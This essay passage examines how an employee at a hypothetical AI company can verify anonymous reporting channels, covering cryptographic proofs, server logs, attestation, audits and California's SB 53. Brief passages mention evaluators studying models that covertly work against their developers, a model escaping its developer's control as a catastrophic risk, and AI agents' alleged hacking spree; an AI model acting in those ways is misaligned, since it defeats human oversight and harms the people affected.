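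A larger ring hides Mara better but proves less about her. If she signs as one of the 2,000 staff, the regulator learns only that she works at Larkfield. If she signs as one of the forty testers, her account is more credible, but board members have forty suspects instead of 2,000. The larger ring doesn't hide her any better from her manager, because the text has already narrowed his list to the testers. For most purposes she should use the largest ring that proves what the recipient needs to know. She should also use the same ring for a follow-up, because the author of two connected messages must belong to both rings.

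### Membership, access and truth

Proof of employment doesn't show that the author had access to the facts or that the report is true. A receptionist who has heard a rumour about the unfinished test could sign as one of the 2,000 staff, and so could an engineer with a grudge who made the story up. A badge doesn't show these things either, and a regulator also has to investigate reports from people who give their names.

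The proof can help a regulator decide which messages to read first. If it has a hundred unsigned messages about Larkfield, it can start with the ones that insiders must have written. To test their contents, it could compare them with what Larkfield has declared, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests inspectors do in interviews with employees. Mara could help by mentioning an internal record that the regulator can request, if enough people know that the record exists. The regulator should still read the other messages, since a contractor without a staff key may know more about the tests than most employees.

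### Keys that staff already have

The main practical obstacle is that few employees have a public key that outsiders can connect to their name. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* found only one real use of ring signatures, in the cryptocurrency Monero, which does not supply keys tied to known people. The author saw more promise in Nostr, a social media protocol whose users hold their own keys, and in Nostringer, a tool that makes ring signatures from those keys. But Nostringer had not undergone a security audit, and the author did not expect many Anthropic or OpenAI employees to join Nostr. A reader suggested using keys from the messaging app Signal, which many employees may already have, but conceded that the normal app doesn't display those keys and that it would be hard to confirm whose they were.

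An *anonymous credential* works without a list of public keys. An issuer that knows where Mara works gives her a signed digital statement that she works at Larkfield. She sends the regulator a *zero-knowledge proof* instead of the statement itself. The proof convinces the regulator that she holds a valid statement about Larkfield without revealing anything else in it. In a well-designed system, even the issuer can't recognise her when she uses the credential. The regulator still has to trust the issuer to give credentials only to real employees.

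*StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) describes a public message board of the same name that works similarly, using accounts that many staff already have. The user signs in with a Google work account, and Google returns a signed token containing the user's name, email address and company domain. The app also has Google include a *hash* of the user's message, a short code computed from the text. The user's browser then produces a zero-knowledge proof that Google signed a token with this hash and domain, while the name and email address stay on the user's device. Other users can check the proof in their own browsers. *Nozee* (Guo and Chung, 2023) describes an earlier project that also let people prove anonymously that they belonged to an organisation.

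StealthNote shows that anonymous proof of employment can work without the employer's cooperation, but it has several weaknesses as a channel for someone like Mara:

- In the design that Lisa A. describes, the hash is public and is also in the token that Google signed. If Google keeps records of its tokens, it can look up which account requested that hash. This matters most to staff at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would be the one looking. Mixing a secret random number into the message before hashing it would prevent this.
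- A company that manages its staff's Google accounts may be able to see which outside apps they sign in to, and so learn that Mara used StealthNote even if it can't tell which post is hers.
- The proof covers control of an email address at the company's domain. A contractor may have one, while a former employee usually doesn't, although the 2024 letter asked for a process that both current and former employees could use.
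- The public data don't show whether two posts share an author. This protects Mara from having her posts linked, but one employee could pose as twenty.
- StealthNote's operator stores the posts and, as the author of *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* points out, can censor them. A valid proof doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the message.

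## What the reporter can check

Anyone can check a ring signature on their own computer, and a forged one will fail. The text above Larkfield's reporting form contains a different kind of claim from the vendor: "We keep no logs of who submits a report." Mara would like to check that claim too before she relies on it.

Verification takes evidence that would differ if the claim were false, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a given piece of evidence is worth:

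odds after the evidence = odds before × Pr(evidence if true) ÷ Pr(evidence if false)

If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The sentence above the form has a ratio close to 1, because vendors that keep logs would print it too. A valid ring signature has a very large ratio, because someone without a key on the list has almost no chance of producing one. Much evidence falls in between, so verification is a matter of degree.

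### The argument about server logs

There is a short argument that Mara can never verify the vendor's sentence:

1. Her only evidence about the server is what it sends back to her device.
2. A server that keeps logs can send back exactly what a server without logs would send.
3. Evidence that would be the same either way verifies nothing.

Mara sees the same page whether the vendor saves her network address to a file or discards it, so she can't tell an honest vendor from a lying one. An honest vendor therefore can't earn any extra trust through the form.

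Mara may also get evidence from outside the server's replies. A former employee of the vendor might talk, or a court might order the vendor to produce its logs and the vendor might swear, under penalty for lying, that it has none. Such evidence has some weight, but it usually arrives late, concerns the past and depends on other people. If Larkfield confronts her with the minute at which she used the form, she learns that somebody kept a record. She learns little if nothing happens, because a vendor can keep logs for years before anyone asks for them.

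Some servers that keep logs show visible signs of it, but others look innocent. Suppose Mara starts out 80% sure that the vendor keeps no logs, and half of the vendors that do keep them leave a visible sign, such as a tracking program in the page. If she finds a sign, she can show that the vendor's promise is false. If she looks and finds none, she can be 89% sure that the promise is true, but she can't prove it, because a vendor that hid its logging carefully would pass the same test.

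The vendor may also be sincere but mistaken. The company that hosts its server may keep its own records, or an engineer may switch on logging next month to trace a fault, which even a perfect check today would not rule out.

The argument therefore holds in a narrower form: Mara can't rule out, from her dealings with the server alone, that a competent operator keeps logs. Engineers have several responses, most of which are meant to give her better evidence about the server. One instead makes the server's behaviour matter less.

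### Published code and reproducible builds

The vendor could publish its source code, as the developers of SecureDrop do. If competent people read the code and find nothing that stores addresses, they have good evidence about the program but none about the server. The vendor could run a different program, or run the published one and keep logs in other software on the same machine.

A *reproducible build* closes part of this gap. Computers usually run a compiled file made from the source code. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date, so it is hard to tell whether a file came from the published source. If the developers remove these differences, everyone who compiles the source gets an identical file, and anyone can compare its hash with that of the distributed file.

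This works well for an app on Mara's phone. She, or someone she trusts, can confirm that the app matches code that encrypts her report and attaches no identifying number. It doesn't work for the server, because she has no copy of the server's file to compare. A web form falls between the two. Her browser receives the page's code, so she could examine it, but the server sends a new copy at every visit and could send her a different copy from the one everyone else gets.

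### Attestation of the running server

*Remote attestation* is an attempt to give her the missing hash. The server's program runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system of whoever runs it. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), by the French cybersecurity agency, sets out how a user can check what is running there:

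1. The processor computes a hash of the program and puts it in a report, along with the processor's model and firmware version.
2. It signs the report with a key held in the hardware. The manufacturer has in turn signed that key.
3. The user's software checks both signatures, then compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. The report can also contain an encryption key for the connection, so that the user's data goes to the program that she has just checked.

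If the code is published and the build is reproducible, this would let Mara link the program handling her report to source code that people have read. A version with logging added would produce a different hash, so a server that logs could not pass as easily for one that doesn't.

*A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, describes how the messaging app Signal adopted the technique in 2017 to find which of a user's contacts have the app. The app checks that the server is running the expected open-source code. In one Apple system, the user's device determines whether a server is acceptable. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues used a trusted execution environment in CoverDrop to mix real messages with decoys inside the news organisation.

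The weak point is physical access, which processor makers exclude from their security guarantees. ANSSI concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who fear such an attack from their provider to find a provider they trust or use their own hardware. Mara can do neither, because the vendor she wants to check chose the machine and may own it.

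*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that such an attacker, after extracting the signing key from a processor, could forge reports for a program that is running with no protection at all. Attestation shows what code is running but not where, so Mara can't tell whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or on the vendor's workbench. One remedy, proposed by Intel, is for the data centre's owner to sign a statement that a particular processor belongs to it. Mara would then be relying on the owner's records, and a dishonest owner could carry the machine out of the building and still have it pass the check until the statement expired or the owner updated those records.

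ANSSI is also sceptical of "confidential services", which a cloud provider runs for many customers in protected environments. It says users can never meaningfully attest them. That seems too sweeping, since Signal's app can compare the service with a published program, but it applies to a vendor that publishes no code. It also applies to a web form whose page displays a message that the check succeeded, since the vendor wrote the page.

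Even flawless attestation cannot show Mara that nobody recorded her visit, which is one of the things she cares about most. It could support the claim that the program does not store her address, but the protected environment consists only of processor and memory. Her connection reaches it through ordinary network equipment, and whoever runs that equipment can record her address and the time without touching the program.

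### Withholding the data

The vendor can't log what it never receives, so Mara can assume that it keeps everything it does receive and ask whether that would identify her, rather than whether it keeps logs. To the extent that it wouldn't, her own actions secure her anonymity. The rest of her anonymity depends on the operator's restraint, and the argument about logs applies to it in full.

| What the vendor could log | Can Mara withhold it? | What she still depends on |
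|---|---|---|
| Name and email address | Yes | Her own care |
| Network address | Yes, by sending through relays | Enough honest relays |
| Time of sending | Partly | Other people using the channel at about the same time |
| Contents of the report | Partly | How many people knew the same facts |

She can check the first row completely, because she knows what she typed. The other rows involve people she can't observe. A relay network such as Tor hides her address from the vendor by passing her message through several computers, but the relays could pool their records. *Lacan* (2026), which describes a newer network that combines anonymity with accountability, guarantees a sender's anonymity only if at most one relay on her path is corrupt and the directory and verifier are honest. *Pepper* (2026), a design for anonymous broadcasting, allows for an observer who sees all the network's traffic,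 but assumes the observer controls only some of the servers.

Mara therefore still has to trust someone when she uses relays, but she trusts the relay operators instead of the vendor. The change is worthwhile because Larkfield pays the vendor, and one dishonest employee at the vendor could expose her. The relay operators have no particular interest in Larkfield, and several of them would have to cooperate to expose her.

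The steps a reporter takes to protect herself can also make her conspicuous. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the advice that newspapers give to sources and found it hazardous. In one example, a source is one of only six people with access to a document. Contacting a journalist through Signal may be unwise if none of the other five ever use it, because having the app would make the source stand out even if the encryption worked perfectly.

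For a yes-or-no question, Mara could protect herself without relays. Richter and Kusner note that earlier proposals randomise each report as the reporter submits it, so that she doesn't have to trust the auditor. Suppose a regulator asks all 2,000 staff whether they know of an unfinished safety test. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails lets a second toss choose the answer. Someone who knows of such a test says yes 75% of the time, and someone who doesn't says yes 25% of the time. Even if the regulator publishes every answer with names attached, Mara's "yes" will prove little, and she can be sure of this without trusting anyone because she tossed the coins herself.

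But the regulator also learns little. It would expect 500 yeses if nobody knew of an unfinished test and 520 if the forty testers did, and chance alone moves the total by about 19 either way. Mara also can't use coins to tell the regulator which test was unfinished.

### Individual and universal verifiability

Researchers on electronic voting distinguish two kinds of check that don't require trusting election officials. *Individual verifiability* means a voter can confirm that the public list of recorded ballots includes hers, unaltered. *Universal verifiability* means anyone can confirm that the announced result follows from that list.

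A reporting channel could have something similar. The vendor could give Mara a code computed from her report and publish the codes of all reports in a log that it can't secretly edit. She could look for her own code, and anyone could count how many reports had received an answer by the deadline. *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for the EU Directive with an auditable log of this general kind. Auditors could check whether the handlers followed the procedure and how they dealt with the substance of the reports. The system also provides for "controlled identity disclosure", so it is not meant to hide the reporter from everyone in all circumstances.

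The election analogy works for the handling of a report but fails for anonymity. A missing ballot leaves a gap in the public list, but copying an address removes nothing from it, so no public log could show that the vendor hadn't also saved Mara's address privately. Elections have the same limitation, since a voter who finds her ballot on the list has learned nothing about whether an official knows how she voted.

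There are also far fewer reporters than voters. If officials discard 50 ballots and each affected voter has a 5% chance of checking, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If a vendor buries one report about Larkfield, only Mara could notice by checking.

Publishing the evidence is also riskier than in an election. An election's list can be published after everyone has voted, but Larkfield can see from a new entry in a reporting log that somebody has just complained. Designers of voting systems try to keep a voter's receipt from revealing her choice, in case her employer demands to see it. Mara's code is dangerous even if it reveals nothing about what she reported, because having a code shows that she made a report.

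For anonymity, individual verifiability covers roughly what Mara secures through her own actions. The closest thing to universal verifiability is a public attestation report, which anyone can check against published code, though this check has all the weaknesses described above.

### Proofs about a design

A vendor might tell Mara that mathematicians have proved its system anonymous. Such proofs exist for some communication protocols and can be much stronger evidence than a promise, but only about the design.

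*A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (Hirschi, Baelde and Delaune, 2017) gives a way to prove anonymity and unlinkability with software. A protocol is unlinkable if an attacker can't distinguish the real system, where each user may take part many times, from an imaginary one where each user takes part at most once. It is anonymous if a session by a user whose identity the attacker knows looks the same as a session by somebody else. The proofs hold against an attacker who can read, block and alter every message, for any number of users and sessions.

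Software struggles to check such comparisons directly, so Hirschi and colleagues proved that two simpler conditions are enough:

- *Frame opacity* means that the messages show no telltale relations to each other. Suppose a reader sends a random number to a chip, and the chip encrypts it with its own key and sends it back. An attacker who always sends the same number will always get the same answer from the same chip. He never learns whose chip it is, but he can follow it around.
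- *Well-authentication* means that a device's checks succeed only if it has had an honest exchange with its proper partner. Otherwise an attacker could replay an old message to a chip and see whether it accepts. If it does, it is the chip from before.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a protocol can fail one and still be private. The team's tool, UKano, confirmed unlinkability for nine of thirteen protocol variants, three of them with a little manual help, and led the team to attacks on the other four. The protocols included those that electronic passports use to exchange data with border readers.

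Some of the results concern anonymous credentials like the one Mara might use to prove that she works at Larkfield. In one protocol, a security chip proves that it holds a credential from a certain issuer. Users with the same issuer were unlinkable, but users with different issuers were not, because each proof shows the issuer's public key. This is acceptable for Mara if the issuer covers all 2,000 staff, since she wants the regulator to know where she works. But if her team of three had its own issuer, the proof would expose her as one of three people.

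The theorem doesn't cover Larkfield's channel. It applies to two-party protocols that keep no state between sessions, while a reporting channel has a reporter, an operator and a recipient, and its mailbox has to retain earlier messages. The theorem also uses an idealised model of cryptography. In one case, a tool that models the mathematics more faithfully showed that a passport protocol failed a condition UKano had confirmed, although the failure did not lead to an attack on unlinkability.

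A proof also applies only to a particular observer. The passport result concerns protection from someone nearby with a radio receiver, not from the border officer reading the traveller's passport. A vendor's proof that its channel hides Mara from anyone watching the network would not show what the vendor itself can see.

Passports also show how a deployment can depart from its design. French passports sent back one of two errors, depending on which check a message had failed. An attacker who had overheard a passport's exchange at a border could later replay a message from it and recognise the passport by the error. British passports followed the same standard but sent one error for both failures, and Hirschi and colleagues proved that version unlinkable.

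Even that version was vulnerable. *Discovering ePassport Vulnerabilities using Bisimilarity* (Horne and Mauw, 2020) describes how a modified reader could re-identify a passport that had recently passed through a checkpoint. The UN's aviation agency, which sets the standard, confirmed that this was possible, but only for a short time and without exposing the personal data on the chip.

Horne and Mauw used a stricter definition than the one in Hirschi and colleagues' proof, in which they found no mistake. The proof required that every sequence of events an attacker could observe in the real system could also occur in the imaginary one. Horne and Mauw also required the two systems to have matching options open after each step, and their attack exploits a point where the options differ. A 2010 claim had used the stricter definition, but the checking software accepted its proof only because of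 a bug. Nobody published a counterexample until 2019.

A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how likely each suspect is. *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (2025) adds probabilities to automated checking. One of its examples is Crowds, in which users forward a message at random among themselves before it leaves the group. The method confirms that a corrupt user who gets the message after its first forwarding is equally likely to expose any of the possible senders. This is close to what Mara wants to know, but the result still assumes that everyone's software follows the design.

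### Whether trust can be removed altogether

All the replies so far require Mara to trust somebody, such as a chip maker, a data centre or a set of relays. In *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels*, Agrikola, Couteau and Maier (2022) asked whether this is unavoidable. They considered a whistleblower who can only use channels that show who sent each message, like a company chat where everyone posts under their own name. Mara would need to hide a disclosure in an ordinary-looking conversation with Tom, without his help or knowledge, so that anyone could extract it but nobody could tell which of them had put it there.

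In their model, Tom's messages are random strings, because known techniques can disguise random strings as ordinary conversation. In a simple scheme, Mara reveals one bit, a yes or a no, by posting it, while Tom posts a random bit. If the two bits agree, readers accept that value, and if they differ, readers toss a coin. Readers get the right answer 75% of the time. But an observer who already knows the answer can identify Mara whenever the bits differ. If he guesses when they agree, he names the right person 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing alone. If Mara keeps repeating her bit, readers become certain of the answer, but the observer also becomes certain that she is the source.

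Agrikola and colleagues proved that no protocol with a feasible number of rounds can make the chance of a garbled message and the observer's advantage over guessing both negligible by the usual cryptographic standard. This holds even for a single-bit message, with any number of bystanders like Tom, and with extremely powerful cryptographic tools.

The idea behind the proof is that the observer replaces one person's last message with random noise and checks whether the disclosure still comes out. If that person was Tom, it does, because his messages were already noise. If it was Mara, the disclosure should become slightly less reliable. For her to stay hidden, the observer must not notice a difference, so the disclosure must survive almost undamaged. But then he can replace the message before that, and the one before that, until none of Mara's messages are left. The disclosure can't survive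 that, so at some point he must notice a difference, which identifies her as the source. The full proof is more delicate, because small losses add up over many rounds. It compares two damaged copies of the conversation, one for each suspect.

They also found a limited way round the result. If the protocol has *c* rounds, Mara can stay hidden from observers whose computing effort is well below *c*². Each of her messages raises the chance that the readers get the right bit, from 50% to 100% over the whole protocol, and the contribution of any one message is too small to detect without a lot of computation. This gives little protection, because with 1,000 rounds *c*² is on the order of a million steps, which a phone can do in well under a second. Hiding from an observer who can do 10¹⁸ steps would take more than a billion rounds.

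The scheme also requires *ideal obfuscation*, a perfect way to publish a program that people can run but not understand. Someone has to create that program honestly, because it contains secret keys. Agrikola and colleagues argue that trusting a single setup is a much weaker requirement than trusting helpers every time, though it still requires trust. They describe their study as purely theoretical and leave open whether a scheme could resist all feasible observers if Mara accepted a small but not negligible risk of exposure.

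The theorem doesn't apply if Mara has a truly untraceable way to communicate, such as a letter that nobody sees her post. Agrikola and colleagues call this a physical assumption that is hard to guarantee. The theorem also doesn't require her to trust the vendor. Bystanders who merely chat can't replace honest helpers, but she can choose a system with many helpers, none of them indispensable. Agrikola and colleagues list more than a dozen earlier systems, all of which rely on servers that don't collude.

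*A Provably Secure Network Protocol for Private Communication* (2025) presents a decentralised network that needs neither a trusted setup nor a minimum share of honest participants. This may be consistent with the theorem, because participants in a routing network run the protocol and pass messages along, whereas Tom does neither. But it suggests that designers can build systems that require less trust than most existing ones do.

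### Dependence on other people

Even if Mara had a channel with none of these flaws, she would still depend on what other people did with her report. In *Snitches Get Stitches*, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues looked for a better technology for sources and concluded that a whistleblower is "often at the mercy of motivations and abilities of others". In most of the cases they read from a British whistleblowing charity, anonymity technology could have done little for the whistleblower because only a few people, and sometimes only one, had known the facts.

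They modelled disclosure as a game. The whistleblower decides whether to leak, and what happens to her depends on whether a journalist believes her, whether the public takes her side, whether her boss thinks it worthwhile to hunt for her, and whether a regulator protects her. In one branch, the journalist asks the boss to confirm the facts, and the boss has the story suppressed. Mara can't verify any of this in advance. The model shows where she depends on others, but not how often they let people like her down, because its probabilities are symbols rather than measurements.

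Even a skilled reporter depends on the person who receives her report. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, knew more about anonymity than almost any other source. But the first journalist he contacted found encrypted email too much trouble, so Snowden had to reach him through another journalist.

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues think that reporters do best where a regulator has strong reasons of its own to act. Many tax authorities, for example, have working reporting channels for company staff and often pay substantial rewards. The researchers follow the same reasoning when they find a flaw in a payment system. They report it to the banking regulators instead of the banks, which removes the threat of legal action against them.

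## What an auditor or a regulator can check

Mara can't tell from the reporting form whether the vendor keeps logs, because a server that keeps them can send her the same page as one that doesn't. An auditor can visit the vendor's office and check. A regulator can order the vendor to hand over its records, and can punish it for lying about them. But Mara then depends on what the auditor or regulator chose to examine, and on what they do with anything they learn about her.

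### Inside the vendor's systems

Suppose Larkfield hires auditors to test the vendor's sentence, "We keep no logs of who submits a report." They have several places to look:

- *Configuration.* The settings of the web server, and of the firewall in front of it, determine whether they record visitors' network addresses.
- *Retention settings.* These determine how long the vendor keeps reports, logs and backups. A log that the server deletes after a week can still identify anyone who reported in the past week.
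- *Access rights.* The auditors can list everyone who is able to open a case file, including the vendor's support staff, and see who has done so.
- *Contracts.* The vendor's contract with Larkfield may let Larkfield ask for technical data about a report. Its contract with a hosting company may let that company keep records of its own.

The auditors can also send test reports. They use a device whose network address they know, note the time, and put an unusual word in the text. Then they search the vendor's database, server logs, firewall records, backups and support mailbox for all three. The word should appear only in the case file and its backups, and the address should appear nowhere. If the address appears, the sentence on the form is false. The vendor shouldn't know when the test will happen, or it could switch off its logging for the day.

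In the earlier example, Mara was 80% sure that the vendor kept no logs, and finding no visible signs of logging raised that to 89%. If the auditors would catch nine out of ten vendors that keep logs, a clean result raises her confidence from 89% to 99%, provided she trusts the auditors.

Records of which staff opened a case file help protect reporters, although records of who visited the form can expose them. A vendor that kept no logs at all could not detect, for instance, that an administrator with no part in the investigation had read Mara's report.

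An audit of the vendor also doesn't cover Larkfield's own network and laptops. It would not reveal that Larkfield's network administrator can see Mara's laptop connect to the form, or that monitoring software on the laptop records what she types.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates

A vendor is more likely to offer customers one of two standard documents on information security in general than the results of an audit like this.

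A *SOC 2 report* is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's *controls*, the procedures and technical safeguards it uses to meet certain criteria. The firm follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. In a Type I report, the auditors assess the design of the controls on a particular date. In a Type II report, they also assess whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and list their tests and any failures they found.

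"Confidentiality" here means protecting information that the company has agreed to treat as confidential, and a hotline vendor makes such agreements mainly with its customer, Larkfield. If the contract entitled Larkfield to the network address behind each report, the vendor could send it the addresses over a secure connection and still get a clean opinion. The privacy category is more relevant, because it covers how a company handles personal information and whether it follows its own privacy notice. But if the notice says that the vendor logs addresses for security purposes, the vendor can log them without violating it.

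*ISO/IEC 27001* is an international standard for the policies and routines an organisation uses to manage its information security risks. A certification body audits these and issues a certificate, normally for three years, with smaller annual audits in between. The certificate applies to a stated scope, which might be the whole company or a single data centre. The organisation assesses its own risks and explains in a "statement of applicability" which of the standard's reference controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. A certificate is evidence that the vendor manages risks systematically within the scope. If the vendor never considered the risk that Larkfield might identify a reporter, the certificate is no evidence about that risk.

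Neither document shows that reports are anonymous, and good security practice can work against anonymity. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 includes a reference control for producing, storing, protecting and analysing logs of activity. A vendor that records every visitor's IP address to help detect intruders may be following the standard well, even though those records could help identify a reporter.

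The documents are better evidence of confidentiality, because they can show that the vendor limits who can open case files, closes the accounts of staff who leave, and encrypts its backups. A vendor could make a Type II report relevant to anonymity by listing "the form does not store network addresses" among its controls, since the auditors would then have to test that. Larkfield can check the report for such a control, but Mara probably can't, because vendors usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential.

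### What a good audit can miss

Auditors usually test samples. Suppose an engineer at the vendor switches on detailed logging for five days in the year, to trace a fault, and the auditors check the server's settings for 25 days picked at random. The chance that they miss all five days is

340/365 × 339/364 × 338/363 × 337/362 × 336/361 ≈ 0.70

so they will probably not notice. A complete record of every change to the settings would be better evidence, as long as the engineer can't edit it.

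Audit findings also go out of date. If Mara reports in November, the latest Type II report may cover the year that ended in March, and the vendor may have moved to a new hosting company in June.

Copies of a report may exist in places the auditors never check. The form might email each new report to the compliance team, leaving copies in several mailboxes at Larkfield. SOC 2 rules also let a company leave its suppliers' controls out of the audit report if it says so, and those suppliers often include the hosting company, whose equipment receives every visitor's IP address.

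The auditors' income can matter too, because Larkfield or the vendor would normally pay for the audit and either could hire someone else next year. AI developers face the same problem with outside safety evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The nonprofit evaluator METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on companies for access to their models. Social ties can matter as well. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have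 to withdraw from an audit. For a reporting channel, a friendship between an auditor and a manager would be a direct risk to reporters.

An audit can itself expose reporters. To check whether Larkfield investigates reports properly, the auditors have to read some. If Larkfield receives six reports a year, a reasonable sample may be all six. The auditors then have notes on each case, which they may keep for years. They don't know Mara, so they are unlikely to recognise her from what she wrote. But they may ask her manager whether the team followed up the report about the unfinished test, and he may learn only from that question that someone had reported it.

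Auditors can avoid much of this by using test reports instead of real ones. They can check who opened Mara's file without opening it themselves. If they have to read real reports, they can do so on the vendor's premises and take no copies, and Larkfield can warn reporters on the form that auditors may see what they write.

### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Someone independent might therefore be able to check the companies' reporting channels, but none of the roles that the companies and evaluators have described includes this.

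Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

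Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the role of such evaluators a month earlier, in a passage that Gyges quotes. They would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help to assess whether models and training processes are aligned. The passage doesn't mention reporting channels. A line for reporting breaches of the company's safety policy is arguably a safety practice, but such a broad description doesn't give evaluators a mandate to audit it. METR's team would be well placed to do so, because they could use company equipment to send a test report as an employee would and then ask the IT department what it had recorded.

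OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of work, all concerning models that subvert human control. METR will look at misaligned behaviour in a large training run and at the systems that monitor models, and Goodfire will look at what happens inside models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model alignment, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like".

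Some of Transluce's terms would suit an audit of a reporting channel. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused and how this affected its conclusions. A reader could then tell whether an auditor had found no logs or had never seen the server. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and that term would need changing. Auditors of a hotline would have to remove any case details first, because a board member might recognise a reporter or be the subject of a report.

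Using the evaluators themselves as a reporting channel would be risky for an employee. Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so OpenAI may learn what the employee said. The law may not protect the employee either. OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing information with an outside safety organisation. Commenting on the dismissals in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock said that California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report within their company, but not those who go to private third parties. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that their dismissal might have a chilling effect on other staff.

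Outside evaluators have little whistleblower protection. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that California's legislators dropped protection for them from the state's AI law at the last minute, and that non-disclosure agreements can stop evaluators from taking a concern to the board, a regulator or the public. An evaluator who discovered that a company's anonymous hotline recorded its users might not be free to warn those users.

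### What a regulator can compel

An auditor sees what the client agrees to show, but a regulator with investigative powers can demand other records. It could ask for the vendor's server settings and logs and the hosting company's records, and question engineers under oath. This is stronger evidence than a voluntary answer, because a company that hides a log risks a penalty for obstruction as well as one for keeping the log.

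California used such a power on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. The subpoena was part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's AI models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state sued the company in November and accused it of, among other things, stonewalling state investigations. The case had nothing to do with reporting channels, but if the accusation is true, it shows that even a state's attorney general may need a court's help to get a company's records. A regulator also needs a reason to start looking, and reporters rarely know enough about a faulty channel to provide one.

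Regulators and legislators could also set standards that specify who must not be able to identify the reporter, forbid companies from trying to identify her, and require an independent test of the channel. California's law on anonymous reporting at AI companies does none of these things.

### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires every "large frontier developer" to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which certain employees may "anonymously disclose information" to the company. A large frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis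 by the legal research group LawAI, counted OpenAI as the only publicly known example on 26 January 2026.

Employees can use the process to report either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Mara might find it hard to show that one unfinished test creates such a risk. But the Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Larkfield committed in its framework to completing the test before release, shipping the model without it would be a violation she could report.

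The process is for "covered employees", whom the Act defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Mara, a tester, probably qualifies. Former employees and most contractors do not, although the 2024 letter asked for a process that included former employees. An earlier version of the bill opened the process to any employee, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

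This restriction makes reporters easier to identify. Suppose sixty of Larkfield's 2,000 staff are covered employees. If only they can use the form, a board member who reads a report has sixty suspects instead of 2,000. LawAI makes the same point and thinks companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report. Larkfield would also need to keep other employees out, and the easiest way, a staff login, would identify every user. Opening the form to everyone would solve both problems, and the Act doesn't prevent it.

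The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It therefore needs something like the vendor's mailbox, where the timing of Mara's visits could reveal her identity.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for a compliance team to suppress a report, but it also gives more people the chance to recognise the author, and the Act doesn't require the company to remove identifying details first. If the head of Mara's department is an officer, he will read her report unless it accuses him, and even then the other officers and directors will read it.

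### What the Act leaves out

The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 defines six terms but not "anonymously". The Act also doesn't say from whom the process must hide the reporter's identity. Larkfield could argue that a form with no name field satisfies the requirement even if the server records every visitor's IP address. Mara could reply that such a process is not "reasonable", but the Act doesn't define that word either. LawAI adds that the Act doesn't require a confidentiality policy or expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

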